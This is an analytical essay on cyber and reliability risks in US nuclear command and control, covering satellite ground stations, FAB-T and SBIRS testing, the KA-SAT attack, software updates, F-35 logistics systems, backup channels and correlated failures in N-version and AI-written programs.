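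Ground equipment is usually easier to attack than the satellite. To command a protected satellite directly, an attacker would need a suitable transmitter and the right encryption keys. The control station already has both, and attackers can break into it as they would other computer networks, through a contractor's account, an infected laptop or an altered update. Terminals are numerous and spread out, so one is more likely to go missing and be examined by an attacker.

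Hays and Mineiro (2024) point out in *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that satellites are also easy to track, that nobody can yet repair or upgrade them in orbit, and that China and Russia are developing missiles, lasers and jammers to use against them. A missile strike on a satellite would be obvious, but the victim of an intrusion into a ground station's computers might mistake it for an ordinary fault.

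### AEHF and its successor

The six AEHF satellites, launched between 2010 and 2020, carry many of the links for US nuclear command and also serve conventional forces. Their successor, Evolved Strategic SATCOM (ESS), will focus on strategic operations and add coverage of the Arctic. In 2024 the Space Force planned to buy four ESS satellites and expected the program to cost about $8 billion, according to Hays and Mineiro. None will enter service until the 2030s, so the AEHF satellites will stay in use for years.

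The Space Force is buying the ESS ground software separately from the satellites, in small pieces that competing contractors write in short cycles. Government and industry teams share a cloud platform called Project Enigma, which officials credit with speeding up the work (Bennet, 2026, *Space Systems Command Official Highlights Project Enigma's Benefits to Strategic SATCOM Advancement*). But an intruder on a shared platform could find the work of several companies in one place. If programmers build the control software there, someone could alter it before it is digitally signed, as happened at SolarWinds.

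### The terminal that lost emergency messages

FAB-T, the new satellite terminal for command posts, has the most detailed public test record of any part of this network. It was more than a decade behind schedule when the Air Force gave the work to Raytheon in 2014. It also falls on both sides of the division in the table above, because it can control the AEHF satellites and manage their encryption keys as well as receive nuclear orders. An intruder in a terminal with those functions might be able to reach the satellites.

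The lost and corrupted emergency messages mentioned earlier turned up in flight tests during an assessment from December 2014 to May 2015. According to DOT&E's *FAB-T* report for fiscal year 2015, some of the failures occurred just after a ground terminal switched from one satellite beam to another. Others involved messages written with an older program left over from the Milstar satellites, which AEHF replaced. Faulty software caused the failures, and no attacker was involved. Raytheon fixed most of the problems, and a retest in June 2015 confirmed most of the fixes but found new faults.

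A fault like this can still become a vulnerability, because an attacker who knew that terminals lost messages after changing beams might try to provoke a change at the right moment. The program's cybersecurity test during the same period lasted three days at the contractor's plant and covered only the fixed ground version. DOT&E did not publish the results.

The airborne version also broke down too often. It ran for an average of 131.2 hours between critical failures, against a requirement of 665, according to DOT&E's *FAB-T* report for the following year. If failures occur at a constant rate, a terminal would have about a 9 percent chance of failing during a 12-hour flight, compared with 2 percent for one that met the requirement. These figures are rough because the testers had little data.

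By 2019 the program had fixed many faults, but each new version of the software brought more. DOT&E's *Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T)* report for that year found that most of the new faults appeared only when terminals joined the operational networks. The test networks had too few older terminals, and too few kinds of them, to reproduce operational conditions. STRATCOM therefore started using FAB-T on live networks before the main operational test. This was probably the only way to find such faults, but it also connected unfinished software to networks that carry nuclear messages.

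Equipment to simulate jamming and the effects of a nuclear explosion on radio signals was also running late. Inside Defense later reported that the operational test would finish at the end of fiscal year 2023, three years behind plan. By February 2024 the Air Force had fielded almost all the terminals. Outsiders can't tell how many faults remained, because DOT&E moved the findings from its 2021 entry, *Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T)*, to a restricted edition.

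### Telling missiles from other heat

The warning satellites also depend heavily on ground stations. SBIRS satellites send their data through relay stations to a main control station and a backup, where software combines the readings and calculates a missile's launch and impact points. An intruder who altered the data at one of these stations could create a false picture without tampering with a satellite.

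Borja cites roughly 8,000 infrared events a year, or about 22 a day. About 200 of them are missile launches, or roughly one every two days. If the software and crews mistook one in a thousand of the other 7,800 events for an attack, they would raise nearly eight false alarms a year. Limiting false alarms to one a decade would require an error rate of no more than one in 78,000. Radars and other checks should catch most mistakes before they reach the president, but running those checks leaves less time for a decision.

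It is unclear how thoroughly the Pentagon has tested this system against intruders. Borja wrote that the penetration tests were never completed, but DOT&E's *SBIRS HIGH* report for fiscal year 2016 doesn't go that far. DOT&E recommended that the Air Force plan and carry out such tests early enough to fix problems before operational testing, and that it pay for dedicated security staff and tools. The earlier work was evidently missing or inadequate, but the recommendation doesn't prove that nobody had ever run a test. DOT&E found problems serious enough for classified memos to three Air Force organizations in May 2016 and to the Secretary of the Air Force in June.

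A later version of the ground software performed well in a 2019 test but missed some of its targets, according to DOT&E's *SBIRS* report for that year. The Air Force could not simulate some of the newer threats. DOT&E did not say in this public summary whether the penetration tests had taken place.

The software's job will probably get harder. The Space Force is adding warning satellites in several orbits, and Hays and Mineiro expect that crews used to a few very precise sensors will have to interpret less precise data from many more. Separate organizations are buying the satellites, and a new ground system with a projected cost of $2.4 billion has to combine much of the data. BAE Systems was still hiring suppliers for one of the new constellations in June 2026, when it chose MDA Space to make the antennas (Jewett, 2026, *MDA Space to Supply Antennas to BAE Systems*).

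### The attack on KA-SAT

The best-documented attack on a satellite network took place on February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. The target was the network of KA-SAT, a satellite that provided broadband to homes and businesses across Europe. Its owner, the California company Viasat, had recently bought the business from the French company Eutelsat, and Eutelsat's Italian subsidiary Skylogic still ran the ground operations.

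Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how attackers broke into the ground network through a badly configured VPN device, which lets authorized staff connect to a private network over the internet. They reached the part of the network that managed customers' modems and sent genuine management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Meanwhile, other modems in Ukraine were flooding the network with traffic. Starting shortly after 4:15 a.m. universal time, large numbers of modems across Europe went offline over about 45 minutes. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the satellite.

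Viasat said the attack affected "tens of thousands" of modems. The Record later put the number at 40,000 to 45,000 and reported that thousands never worked again. The network was stable within several days, but many customers waited much longer for service to return. Nearly five weeks after the attack, Viasat had shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems and was still supplying more. A factory reset could have repaired the old ones, but Viasat considered replacement the quicker way to restore service.

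Accounts of how the attack worked have changed. In March 2022, Viasat said it had no evidence that the attackers had used its normal process for updating modems. But according to The Record, the attackers reached a server that delivered updates and used it to install malware that wiped the modems' memory. Andrea Valentino reported in *Aerospace America* that Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher who took apart one of the attacked modems, found only "garbage" in its main memory. Gregory Falco, who co-wrote a Johns Hopkins study of the attack, told Valentino there was "absolutely no empirical evidence" for the flood of traffic.

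In August 2023, Viasat's security chief said that a second line of attack had used "highly technical knowledge of our network" to keep particular terminals from reconnecting, according to CyberScoop. The attackers therefore probably used both malware and floods of traffic, although the evidence for the floods comes mainly from the company. US and Ukrainian officials blamed Russia.

The damage from the 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network spread well beyond Ukraine. The Johns Hopkins study found that operators lost remote control of a fifth of the wind turbines that Enercon ran in Germany. In Ukraine, an official spoke of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war, according to a Reuters report listed in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

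The case is only a partial guide to military systems. A Viasat official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that separate controls had protected every government customer on the same satellite. The damage stayed within the consumer zone, which is good evidence for dividing networks into zones. However, armed forces don't always keep their important traffic on their best-protected links. Valentino reports that modems also failed at Ukrainian military sites, which had presumably been using the consumer service.

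An AEHF control station is unlikely to sit behind a carelessly configured VPN. But AEHF also has terminals that must carry out commands from a central authority, and an attacker who took over that authority could disable many of them at once. Falco argued that under zero trust the break-in "wouldn't have mattered". That seems too optimistic, because the commands came from the part of the network that was meant to send them. Requiring a second person to approve any command that affects more than a few terminals would probably have helped more.

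The comparison is most worrying for recovery time. Restoring a network within hours is respectable for a broadband company but much too slow for a launch order, which would have to be sent another way, such as by very-low-frequency radio.

### Should nuclear messages share commercial satellites?

Using far more satellites makes a satellite network harder to destroy. General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command and control were spread across 400 of them. General Hyten had made a similar point in 2017, when he called the SBIRS satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is now building a hybrid architecture, which combines military satellites with commercial and allied ones.

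Much of the money is going to companies that also sell to the public. In May 2026 the Space Force gave SpaceX a contract worth nearly $2.3 billion for a military network called the Space Data Network Backbone (Wolfe, 2026, *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI*). A few weeks later Viasat won a contract under a program for protected tactical communications (Holmes, 2026, *Viasat Secures PTS-G U.S. Space Force SSC Swarm 1 Contract*). It is unclear whether the SpaceX network will carry any nuclear traffic.

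Hays and Mineiro open their paper with Saltzman's question but are less enthusiastic than he is. They think the hybrid approach clearly helps most military missions but is "not necessarily optimal for NC3". Buying commercial parts and building quickly suits a large constellation whose owner can tolerate losing some satellites. They warn that the same practices may be dangerously incompatible with nuclear standards and could leave flaws that hackers exploit for decades.

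Hays and Mineiro also warn that having many satellites would not protect a network from a nuclear explosion in low orbit. One explosion could raise radiation there a thousandfold or more, and most satellites without special protection would fail within weeks or months. A launch order in the first hour might still get through, but a president trying to control or end a longer war could lose the network. They therefore want any low-orbit satellites that support nuclear command to have that protection.

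Shared software similarly limits the benefit of adding satellites, because a flaw in the ground system can affect all of them. In an invented example, an enemy has a 70 percent chance of disabling any one satellite, and one survivor is enough to deliver the order. The chance of losing all the satellites is 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12 percent, in a constellation of six and practically zero in a constellation of 400. If the enemy also has a 5 percent chance of breaking into the ground system that controls them all, the total risk is about 16 percent with six satellites and 5 percent with 400, a reduction of about two-thirds. If AI raised the chance of a successful break-in to 30 percent, the totals would be 38 and 30 percent, a reduction of only about a fifth.

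Shabbir (2026) also makes a political case against mixing missions in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, an opinion article first published by SpaceNews. Shabbir accepts that hybrid systems are more resilient and flexible, but argues that their ambiguity is dangerous. If a satellite serves both civilians and nuclear forces, an enemy might attack it for an ordinary military reason and the victim might take the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Leaders would have little time to correct the mistake.

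Most of Shabbir's examples are satellites with several uses, such as GPS, and none shows a government sending launch orders through a private company's network. But the argument about ambiguity doesn't depend on commercial ownership, because AEHF military satellites already carry both nuclear and conventional traffic. An enemy trying only to disrupt a conventional operation could therefore attack a nuclear link.

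ESS should reduce this problem by giving strategic messages their own satellites. But an enemy might then feel freer to attack the satellites that serve conventional forces. Hays and Mineiro cite research by Wilson and Rumbaugh, who doubt that the United States separated the two for strategic reasons.

Shabbir wants governments to classify shared satellites as strategic infrastructure, agree not to attack them, and notify one another of incidents. Notification seems the most useful, because it could keep governments from mistaking a fault for an attack. Classification might deter an attacker, but it would also identify the satellites worth attacking. An agreement would be hard to reach with China, which according to Hays and Mineiro has no understanding with the United States about leaving nuclear command satellites alone.

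A commercial network makes more sense as an extra route for launch orders than as a replacement for protected satellites. An intruder in the network could delay or discard an order but could not forge one. But the extra receiver would give outsiders a way to send data to the terminal, so the receiver's code would have to be as short and as carefully checked as the code that reads orders from AEHF.

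## Maintenance, logistics and software updates for missiles, bombers and submarines

A weapon with no internet connection still exchanges data with the outside world, because people have to maintain it, plan its missions and fix its software. One well-documented example is the F-35A fighter, which isn't part of the nuclear triad but which the Air Force has certified to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb. Two F-35As dropped test versions of the bomb in the last flight test for nuclear design certification, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 ALIS to ODIN Transition Contract Expected Early Next Year*.

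Before an F-35 flight, the pilot loads the mission plan from a memory device nicknamed the "brick". The same device stores maintenance data during the flight, and the ground crew then copies them to a server, as GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) explains. Mechanics also plug in a rugged laptop to read fuel and oil levels or control some of the aircraft's functions, according to DOT&E (2024). Some parts come with an electronic record of their remaining service life, and the aircraft periodically gets new software. Even if the F-35 were air-gapped, people would therefore still carry data across the gap with every flight.

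The Minuteman III needs similar data: test readings from the silos, records of aging parts, target files and occasional new software.

### From the programmer to the weapon

An update to the imaginary message terminal would go through five steps.

| Step | What people do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Programmers change the source code, and a build computer compiles it into a single file | An intruder alters the file on the build computer, or the new code breaks an old function |
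| Signing | An official signs the finished file with a secret key | Someone steals the key, or the official signs a file that nobody tested properly |
| Transport | A courier or military network takes the file to the base | Someone swaps the file or delivers an outdated version |
| Loading | A technician copies the file from a laptop to the terminal | The laptop also carries malicious code, or the power fails halfway through |
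| Verification | The terminal checks the signature, installs the program, restarts and displays its version number | An intruder who already controls the terminal makes it display a false number |

To sign the file, a computer first reduces it to a short fingerprint, H(file), typically 256 bits long. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The computer then uses the secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. The terminal holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, and accepts the file if:

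Verify(public key, H(received file), signature) = true

A valid signature on an update file proves that someone with the secret key signed that exact file, so checking the signature would reveal a file swapped in transit. The check cannot detect tampering on the build computer before signing, as happened at SolarWinds, or prove that the program works.

Attackers could also exploit outdated software, because its signature remains valid. If the supplier fixed a flaw in version 8, reinstalling version 7 would bring the flaw back. The designers can prevent this by making the terminal refuse any version older than the one it has. But if version 8 turns out to be faulty, technicians can't return to version 7 until the supplier signs it again under a higher number.

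Faulty software versions are common. The F-35 program planned three test versions of a release called 30R08 and needed at least 13, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* report for fiscal year 2025. More than 45 months after the first test flight, the release still had not reached ordinary squadrons. Testers wrote 17 reports that year on faults in 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier releases.

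### The update that stopped 16,000 computers at Sandia

On July 19, 2024, a genuine update disabled millions of Windows computers around the world, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike, whose software detects intruders, had sent its customers a small file of new detection rules. One rule required a 21st piece of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The program looked for the missing item outside its own part of memory and crashed Windows, often again at every restart. CrowdStrike's automatic check had missed the error because the checking program also had a bug. The company withdrew the file in less than an hour and a half, but many computers were already crashing before they could download a replacement.

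Sandia National Laboratories' *Information & Security Engineering* reports that the nuclear weapons laboratory had to repair 16,000 computers by hand. Its experts made USB sticks that automated much of the work. Hundreds of employees carried their machines to walk-in help stations, while volunteers went from office to office to fix the rest. By the following Monday they had recovered about 60 percent. Sandia's account does not mention any effect on weapons. But the repair required people to plug USB sticks into thousands of computers, the same practice that let the agent.btz malware into military networks in 2008.

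A missile force is less likely to fail all at once because its updates need certification and are not installed automatically, but repairs could take longer. In a hypothetical case, ten teams that each fixed three missiles a day would need about two weeks to repair the 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs.

The Air Force could limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on one squadron of 50 missiles and waiting before it updates the others. This would catch a fault that appears immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, but not one that appears only when a crew tries to launch. An attacker who planted a fault would probably choose the second kind.

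### What auditors found in the F-35's logistics system

The Autonomic Logistics Information System, or ALIS, has more than 65 applications for managing the F-35's maintenance, spare parts, training and mission planning. Data go from the aircraft to a squadron server, then to a national server, and then to a single central unit owned by Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's main contractor. In 2016, GAO warned that ALIS had no backup infrastructure in case it failed.

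The F-35 support network now serves more than 1,300 aircraft at 42 sites and on 13 ships, though the program had built a support system for only 700 to 800 aircraft. Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who heads the program, gave these figures at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in June 2026 (*To Receive an Update on the F-35 Aircraft Program*, 2026).

ALIS is supposed to clear an F-35 for flight only if every part that needs an electronic record has a complete one. The records are often missing or wrong. Of 263 spare parts that arrived at one location in June 2018, 213 had no electronic record. Another location told GAO that unresolved ALIS problems, mostly bad parts records, had grounded its aircraft for 9,262 hours in a year, or 9 percent of possible flight hours. Users at one location spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year manually tracking information that ALIS should have recorded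 automatically.

Squadron leaders often let aircraft fly despite bad records, and at one location they commonly did so with more than 20 on a single aircraft. Users worried that people who kept ignoring false alerts would eventually ignore a real one. No attacker caused these problems, but they would help an attacker hide, because a squadron used to missing records would probably blame ALIS if an intruder deleted more.

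It is also unclear how long an F-35 squadron could operate without ALIS. In an August 2023 test, a unit disconnected its unclassified server and maintained four F-35As using only laptops for six flying days. It then needed three more days to update its records. The unit had time to prepare, and DOT&E said more testing was needed under other conditions.

The public evidence on security is patchy. DOT&E reported in 2019 that flaws from earlier tests remained unfixed. In 2022 and 2023, testers examined all three levels of ALIS and the laptop's connection to the aircraft, but the Pentagon blacked out the results. The F-35 program office said in early 2025 that it had carried out successful security tests, hardened its hardware and improved its monitoring, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*. In fiscal year 2025, testers completed only three of nine planned tests,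 mainly because the test team had lost staff, but they found more flaws. They could use only permanently grounded aircraft that programmers also needed, so they had to avoid the most disruptive kinds of attack.

### ODIN, the partly new replacement

The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN. ODIN's squadron hardware fits in two cases that together weigh about 140 pounds, while an ALIS server can weigh more than 800 pounds. It also runs ALIS software about twice as fast, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026). ODIN is cloud-based but still relies on systems at the squadron, country and central levels. Government programmers are supposed to write its software, which would reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Lockheed Martin.

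The hardware for ODIN, the successor to the F-35's ALIS logistics system, arrived before the new software and was still running ALIS software in February 2024. Two years later, the Navy gave Lockheed Martin a $47.6 million order to continue the transition, with work due to finish in December 2026. GAO wrote in early 2026 that the Pentagon had renamed ALIS as ODIN, and "renamed" may be a more accurate description of the change so far than "replaced".

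Reusing the old software could also carry its flaws into the new system. In its fiscal 2025 report, as in the three previous years, DOT&E recommended that the program confirm its security fixes in ALIS before moving the software to ODIN. The Pentagon has made more progress in measuring performance. In April 2026, it showed GAO that it had set targets for ODIN and was tracking the system's effect on the fleet. GAO had first recommended performance measures for ALIS in 2014.

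Masiello (2026), in *Statement of Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello*, told senators that the F-35 program was modernizing its logistics systems to allow audits, strengthen government control and connect the aircraft with the wider military. Audits and government control should make the systems easier to secure, but the added connections will make that harder unless the program limits what each connection can access.

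### One AI interface for the Minuteman's records

The Air Force also wants to see the Minuteman III's maintenance data in one place. The roughly 60 systems mentioned earlier range from local hard drives to shared networks, and the Air Force cannot manage them as a whole. Staff spend many hours on tasks such as working out when parts may need replacing.

On July 24, 2026, the Air Force asked companies for an AI agent that could gather design drawings, maintenance data and other records into one interface in near-real time, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). Earlier attempts to build a central system had failed. The first phase would cover sensitive but unclassified information, and the Air Force might add secret information later.

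GAO found that the Minuteman III missile could stay in service until 2050, but with significant maintenance risks, according to TechRadar. Better records could help a great deal. If planners could see that the same component was failing at all three missile bases, they could order replacements before stocks ran out. But the F-35 program shows that a single system can contain thousands of bad records. An AI model might make this worse by filling gaps with plausible guesses, so the interface should show which record each answer came from.

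The main security risk is that one break-in could expose far more. Suppose a spy wants the drawing of a part, the name of its supplier and the schedule for installing it, each stored in a different one of the 60 systems. If the spy has a 10 percent chance of getting into any one system, the chance of getting all three items is 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 1,000. If one interface can read everything, a single break-in is enough. Even if the Air Force cuts the chance of that break-in to 2 percent, the spy is 20 times as likely to get all three.

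On the other hand, a spy who tried all 60 separate systems would have about a 99.8 percent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>60</sup>) of getting into at least one. These numbers are invented and treat each break-in as independent, but they illustrate the Air Force's choice between frequent small losses and a rarer large one.

A large loss of these records could be serious, because it would help someone tamper with a replacement part before it reaches a missile. The Air Force could reduce the danger by giving the AI read-only copies and limiting how much any one user can retrieve. With those limits, the unclassified version seems worth building. Including secret information is harder to justify, because most of the planning benefit probably comes from ordinary data such as stock levels and failure dates.

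The Pentagon is also gathering supplier data through a separate effort. Before the July notice, it awarded $31 million to Air, a company formerly called Govini, whose work includes providing an integrated view of the ICBM supply chain. It is unclear how Air's platform would interact with the new AI agent.

### Bombers and submarines

The Air Force keeps most details of the B-21 bomber secret, but Northrop Grumman, which builds it, has said that new functions will come through frequent software upgrades rather than the large block upgrades used on older aircraft. Frequent upgrades could bring security fixes to the fleet sooner, but the F-35 program had trouble with a similar plan. It intended to deliver new software every six months and later changed the interval to 12. DOT&E concluded that trying to meet the six-month schedule had delayed new functions. Older bombers are becoming more digital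 too. TechRadar reports that 75 B-52s will get a fiber-optic network for the pylons that hold their weapons.

A missile submarine on patrol can't practically download a large update, so large updates have to wait until it returns to port. Very-low-frequency radio carries only a few hundred bits per second, and at 300 a 100-megabyte file would take about a month. According to the Navy, Ohio-class submarines spend an average of 77 days at sea followed by 35 days in port. The Navy office in charge of the Trident missile has told Congress that it periodically renews the electronics and software of the submarines' missile systems, using commercial hardware.

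This schedule gives some protection against a failure like CrowdStrike's, because a bad update installed in port can't spread to submarines at sea. But a submarine may spend 11 weeks on patrol with a flaw that engineers on shore have already fixed.

### Grounded aircraft and failed launches

Faults in logistics software mostly harm readiness, the share of weapons that are fit for use. US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal year 2021 but 44 percent in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Air Force officials blamed the 2025 decline on scarce parts, corrosion and new aircraft that could not perform missions because of software delays. Commanders can see this kind of harm, and they can overrule a bad record. One commander told GAO in the 2020 review that his squadron would fly in wartime despite missing or inaccurate data.

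An attacker harms launch control by blocking a genuine order or getting a weapon to act on a false one. Neither ALIS nor the proposed Minuteman interface carries launch orders. An intruder who took over either system would still need a route from the maintenance records into the weapon itself, and would still face the codes, crews and locks that protect the weapons. On the F-35, the most obvious place to look for such a route is the laptop that can control some aircraft functions.

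Bad maintenance data could also make a weapon unusable without anyone noticing. If someone changed the recorded service life of a missile's igniter from 15 years to 25, technicians would leave old igniters in place and the missiles would still appear ready. The president might discover the problem only after ordering a launch. Test launches could reveal it earlier, but the Air Force fires only a few Minutemen a year. Engineers would have a better chance of catching it if they regularly took apart a sample of old igniters and compared their condition with the records, because an intruder in the database can't change the igniters.

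## Independent backups and analog fallback channels

If one link to a missile field fails, a launch order can still arrive by another. Engineers call this *redundancy*, and it works well against faults that affect one link at a time. It works much less well against a *common-mode failure*, in which a single cause, such as a flaw in shared software, disables several supposedly separate backups at once. *Design diversity*, or building the backups in different ways, makes a shared flaw less likely.

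### The arithmetic of backups

Suppose a launch control center can receive orders over three channels, and each is out of action 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are out at once is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three. The chance of losing everything that way is:

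0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

Unrelated failures add less than one in a million to the probability that all three channels fail, so the total stays at about 0.0005, some 500 times what it would be if the channels were independent. Adding a fourth channel with the same weakness would barely change the risk. Reducing the shared causes from 5 percent of failures to 1 percent would cut it by about four-fifths.

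Extra channels can also make a forged order more likely to succeed, because an intruder can pick the weakest one. The risk depends on how many channels must agree before the crew acts. The table uses invented rates for three independent channels, each of which loses 1 percent of genuine orders and lets through 0.1 percent of forged ones.

| Crew acts on an order from | Genuine order lost | Forged order accepted |
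|---|---|---|
| Any one channel | 1 in a million | 3 in 1,000 |
| Any two channels | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in a million |
| All three channels | 3 in 100 | 1 in a billion |

If crews must receive a launch order over two channels before acting on it, an attack that leaves only one channel working would prevent them from launching. An attack might do this, although the two-channel rule looks like the best compromise in peacetime.

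Missile warning already relies on agreement between satellites and radars. In a 1987 analysis summarized by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, thought it very unlikely that separate sensors would give false warnings at the same time. He added that the system might defeat itself if the sensors shared a failure mode.

The false alarm of 1979 came from a backup computer, not the sensors. According to Blair (2014), in *MAD Fiction*, someone had left a training tape in the backup, which took over when the main computers needed maintenance. It then sent the simulated attack to all the major nuclear command centers.

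### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Extra copies of a program don't protect against a flaw in it, because every copy fails on the same input. A spare pump is useful because identical pumps wear out at different times. The NASA-led study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that even separately written programs may not fail independently, because their faults come from design and not from wear.

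In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the best-known test of this idea. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

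The researchers then ran every program on a million more random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on only about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

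More than one student made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. These students forgot the 180-degree case. Working separately did not prevent this, because all the students found the same parts of the problem difficult.

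Difficult inputs can make independently written programs fail together. Suppose 1 percent of messages are hard, any program has a 50 percent chance of mishandling each hard one, and every program handles the rest correctly. One program fails on 0.5 percent of messages. Two independently written programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25 percent, which is a hundred times the rate expected if their failures were statistically independent. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general theory, and that Littlewood and Miller later showed that sufficiently different methods could in principle do better than independence. This would require the messages that are hard for one method to be easy for the other.

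Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual programming and too little testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were better than those in the critics' own earlier experiments. They found no evidence that the critics' later experiment had tested independence. Meanwhile, a NASA-led project with 20 programs and 921,000 test inputs had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

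The critics were partly right about method. Almeida and colleagues cite later work by Cai and others in which better training and stable specifications greatly reduced shared failures. But Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the matter debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting greatly reduced failures. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three that voted failed on about 40. Knight and Leveson's published failure rates for each program imply that these groups would have failed on about one input in a million if the programs had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining risk about fortyfold.

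### Do AI-written programs share flaws?

Writing a program several times used to be too expensive for most projects, but AI has made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

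The AI programs were better than the students' on average, and 27 of the 48 never failed. But at least two failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was again geometric. To find the smallest circle around three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too large.

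The researchers then tried every possible group of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. The groups that did fail were wrong on about 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419. Such similar totals suggest that two programs with the same mistake were outvoting a correct one.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found much the same on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Groups written by a single model achieved less than 30 percent of that expected gain. Mixing models helped more than changing the language or the prompt. Almeida and colleagues also paired AI programs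 with human ones written years before such models existed. They found that mixing sources can improve reliability, but the size of the improvement depends on the task and the language.

All these experiments measured accidental failures. An attacker who knew of a flaw that shows up on only 419 inputs in a million could trigger it every time. If two of three launch terminals had the same flaw, voting would reliably produce the wrong answer. If their flaws differed, the attacker would need a message that triggered two different flaws at once.

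Low-cost extra versions of the software may be more useful before a system enters service. Engineers can run several on the same messages and investigate every disagreement. This can expose mistakes, unless every version makes them, and can show where the specification is unclear. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a passage about angles that programmers could read in two ways.

### The thin line

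The Pentagon uses the term "thin line" for the minimum set of links meant to survive a nuclear attack. It includes protected satellites, low-frequency radio and airborne command posts. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, Harvey (2019), a former senior Pentagon official, describes the aim as two survivable and physically distinct links between the president and the forces, both two-way where possible. Harvey wanted the government to repair the thin line and design a new system for modern conflicts.

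Low-frequency radio is slow, but it can serve as a backup for sending a launch order because the order is short. Borja puts it at less than 200 characters, or about 1,600 bits in ordinary computer text. At 300 bits per second, it would take a little over five seconds to send, plus time for encryption, error correction and repeats. The same link could not carry the voice and video conferences that Harvey thinks a president would need in a limited nuclear war.

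The links are less separate than they look because the E-6B aircraft serves both submarines and land-based missiles. A fault that grounded the E-6B fleet would weaken two parts of the triad. The two aircraft due to replace it should reduce this problem if they do not share communications equipment.

Blair gives a Cold War example of a backup that depended on one of the links it was supposed to replace. Six Minuteman missiles in Missouri carried radio transmitters that would broadcast the launch order from above if other links failed. Underground crews would load the order and fire the missiles, but the plan relied heavily on an airborne command post to send them the order. The aircraft could also load the order and fire the missiles itself, though less reliably. Blair served in the unit that flew these command posts in the early 1970s, and he writes that nobody there had much confidence that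 the aircraft would survive an attack. His experience was with an older aircraft than the E-6B.

Old radio links can also be vulnerable to hacking. Blair reports that a classified Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could take over the main transmitter for sending launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately act on an unexpected order. The Air Force did not do the same for Minuteman crews, because they might lose their missiles while waiting. Blair cites no public document for this, but the Navy's reported response makes sense because it added a human check without replacing the radio.

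### One loose card and fifty missiles

Shortly before 2 a.m. on October 23, 2010, a lieutenant at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming called a remote command center after all 50 of his squadron's Minuteman III missiles went "down" on the crews' screens, according to VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*. He said his crew had no idea what was happening.

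The squadron had five launch control centers so that if an attack destroyed one, the others could control its missiles. All five shared one communication line and transmitted in turn. A circuit card was not properly seated in one center's computer, and that center jammed the line. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force compared the jamming to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. Early news accounts quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) blamed a power failure, but the later technical analysis pointed to the card.

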